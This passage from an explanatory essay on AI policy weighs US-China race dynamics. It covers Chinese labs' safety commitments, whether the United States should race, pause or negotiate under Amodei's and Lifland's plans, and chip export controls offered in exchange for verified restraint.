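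Chinese companies have promised less on safety than the leading American ones, and several still had no safety framework in mid-2026. Some of their staff feel the same pressure as researchers in California. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match Liu's own programming skills within a year. Liu wrote that stopping would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. The post is mainly about jobs and power, so it doesn't show that Chinese researchers share American fears of losing control of AI.

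### Race, slow down or negotiate first?

Some people think that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley made this argument on the day Amodei published his essay, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their case is strongest if China would race whatever the United States did. In the simplified calculation above, racing is then the better choice unless losing control would be more than about 22 times as bad as winning would be good. But the argument is incomplete, because if China would keep to a joint pause, the same calculation shows that both countries could be better off pausing even if the danger were much lower.

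Amodei would slow down within the lead and try to lengthen it with export controls on chips. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, which is more than the four to nine months that current estimates suggest, so his plan depends on export controls working, diffusion fading or a later agreement.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to compete anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

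The main weakness of this plan is that negotiations can take years. Negotiators took six years to agree on the 1987 missile treaty, and a pause during talks with China would use up the American lead much sooner than that. A pause could still work as a signal if it was short and China could verify it. Lifland's fallback limits the potential loss, but the United States would return to the race with less time to spare.

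Amodei's chip controls and Lifland's negotiations could also interfere with each other. Controls that keep China behind give American developers more time, but they increase hostility. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, greater hostility makes a capable laggard more likely to gamble.

The controls might help more if the United States offered to relax them in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. For AI, the United States could offer chips for medical or commercial use in data centres open to inspectors. But the same chips could train a dangerous model, so the safety of the exchange would depend on how well the inspections worked.
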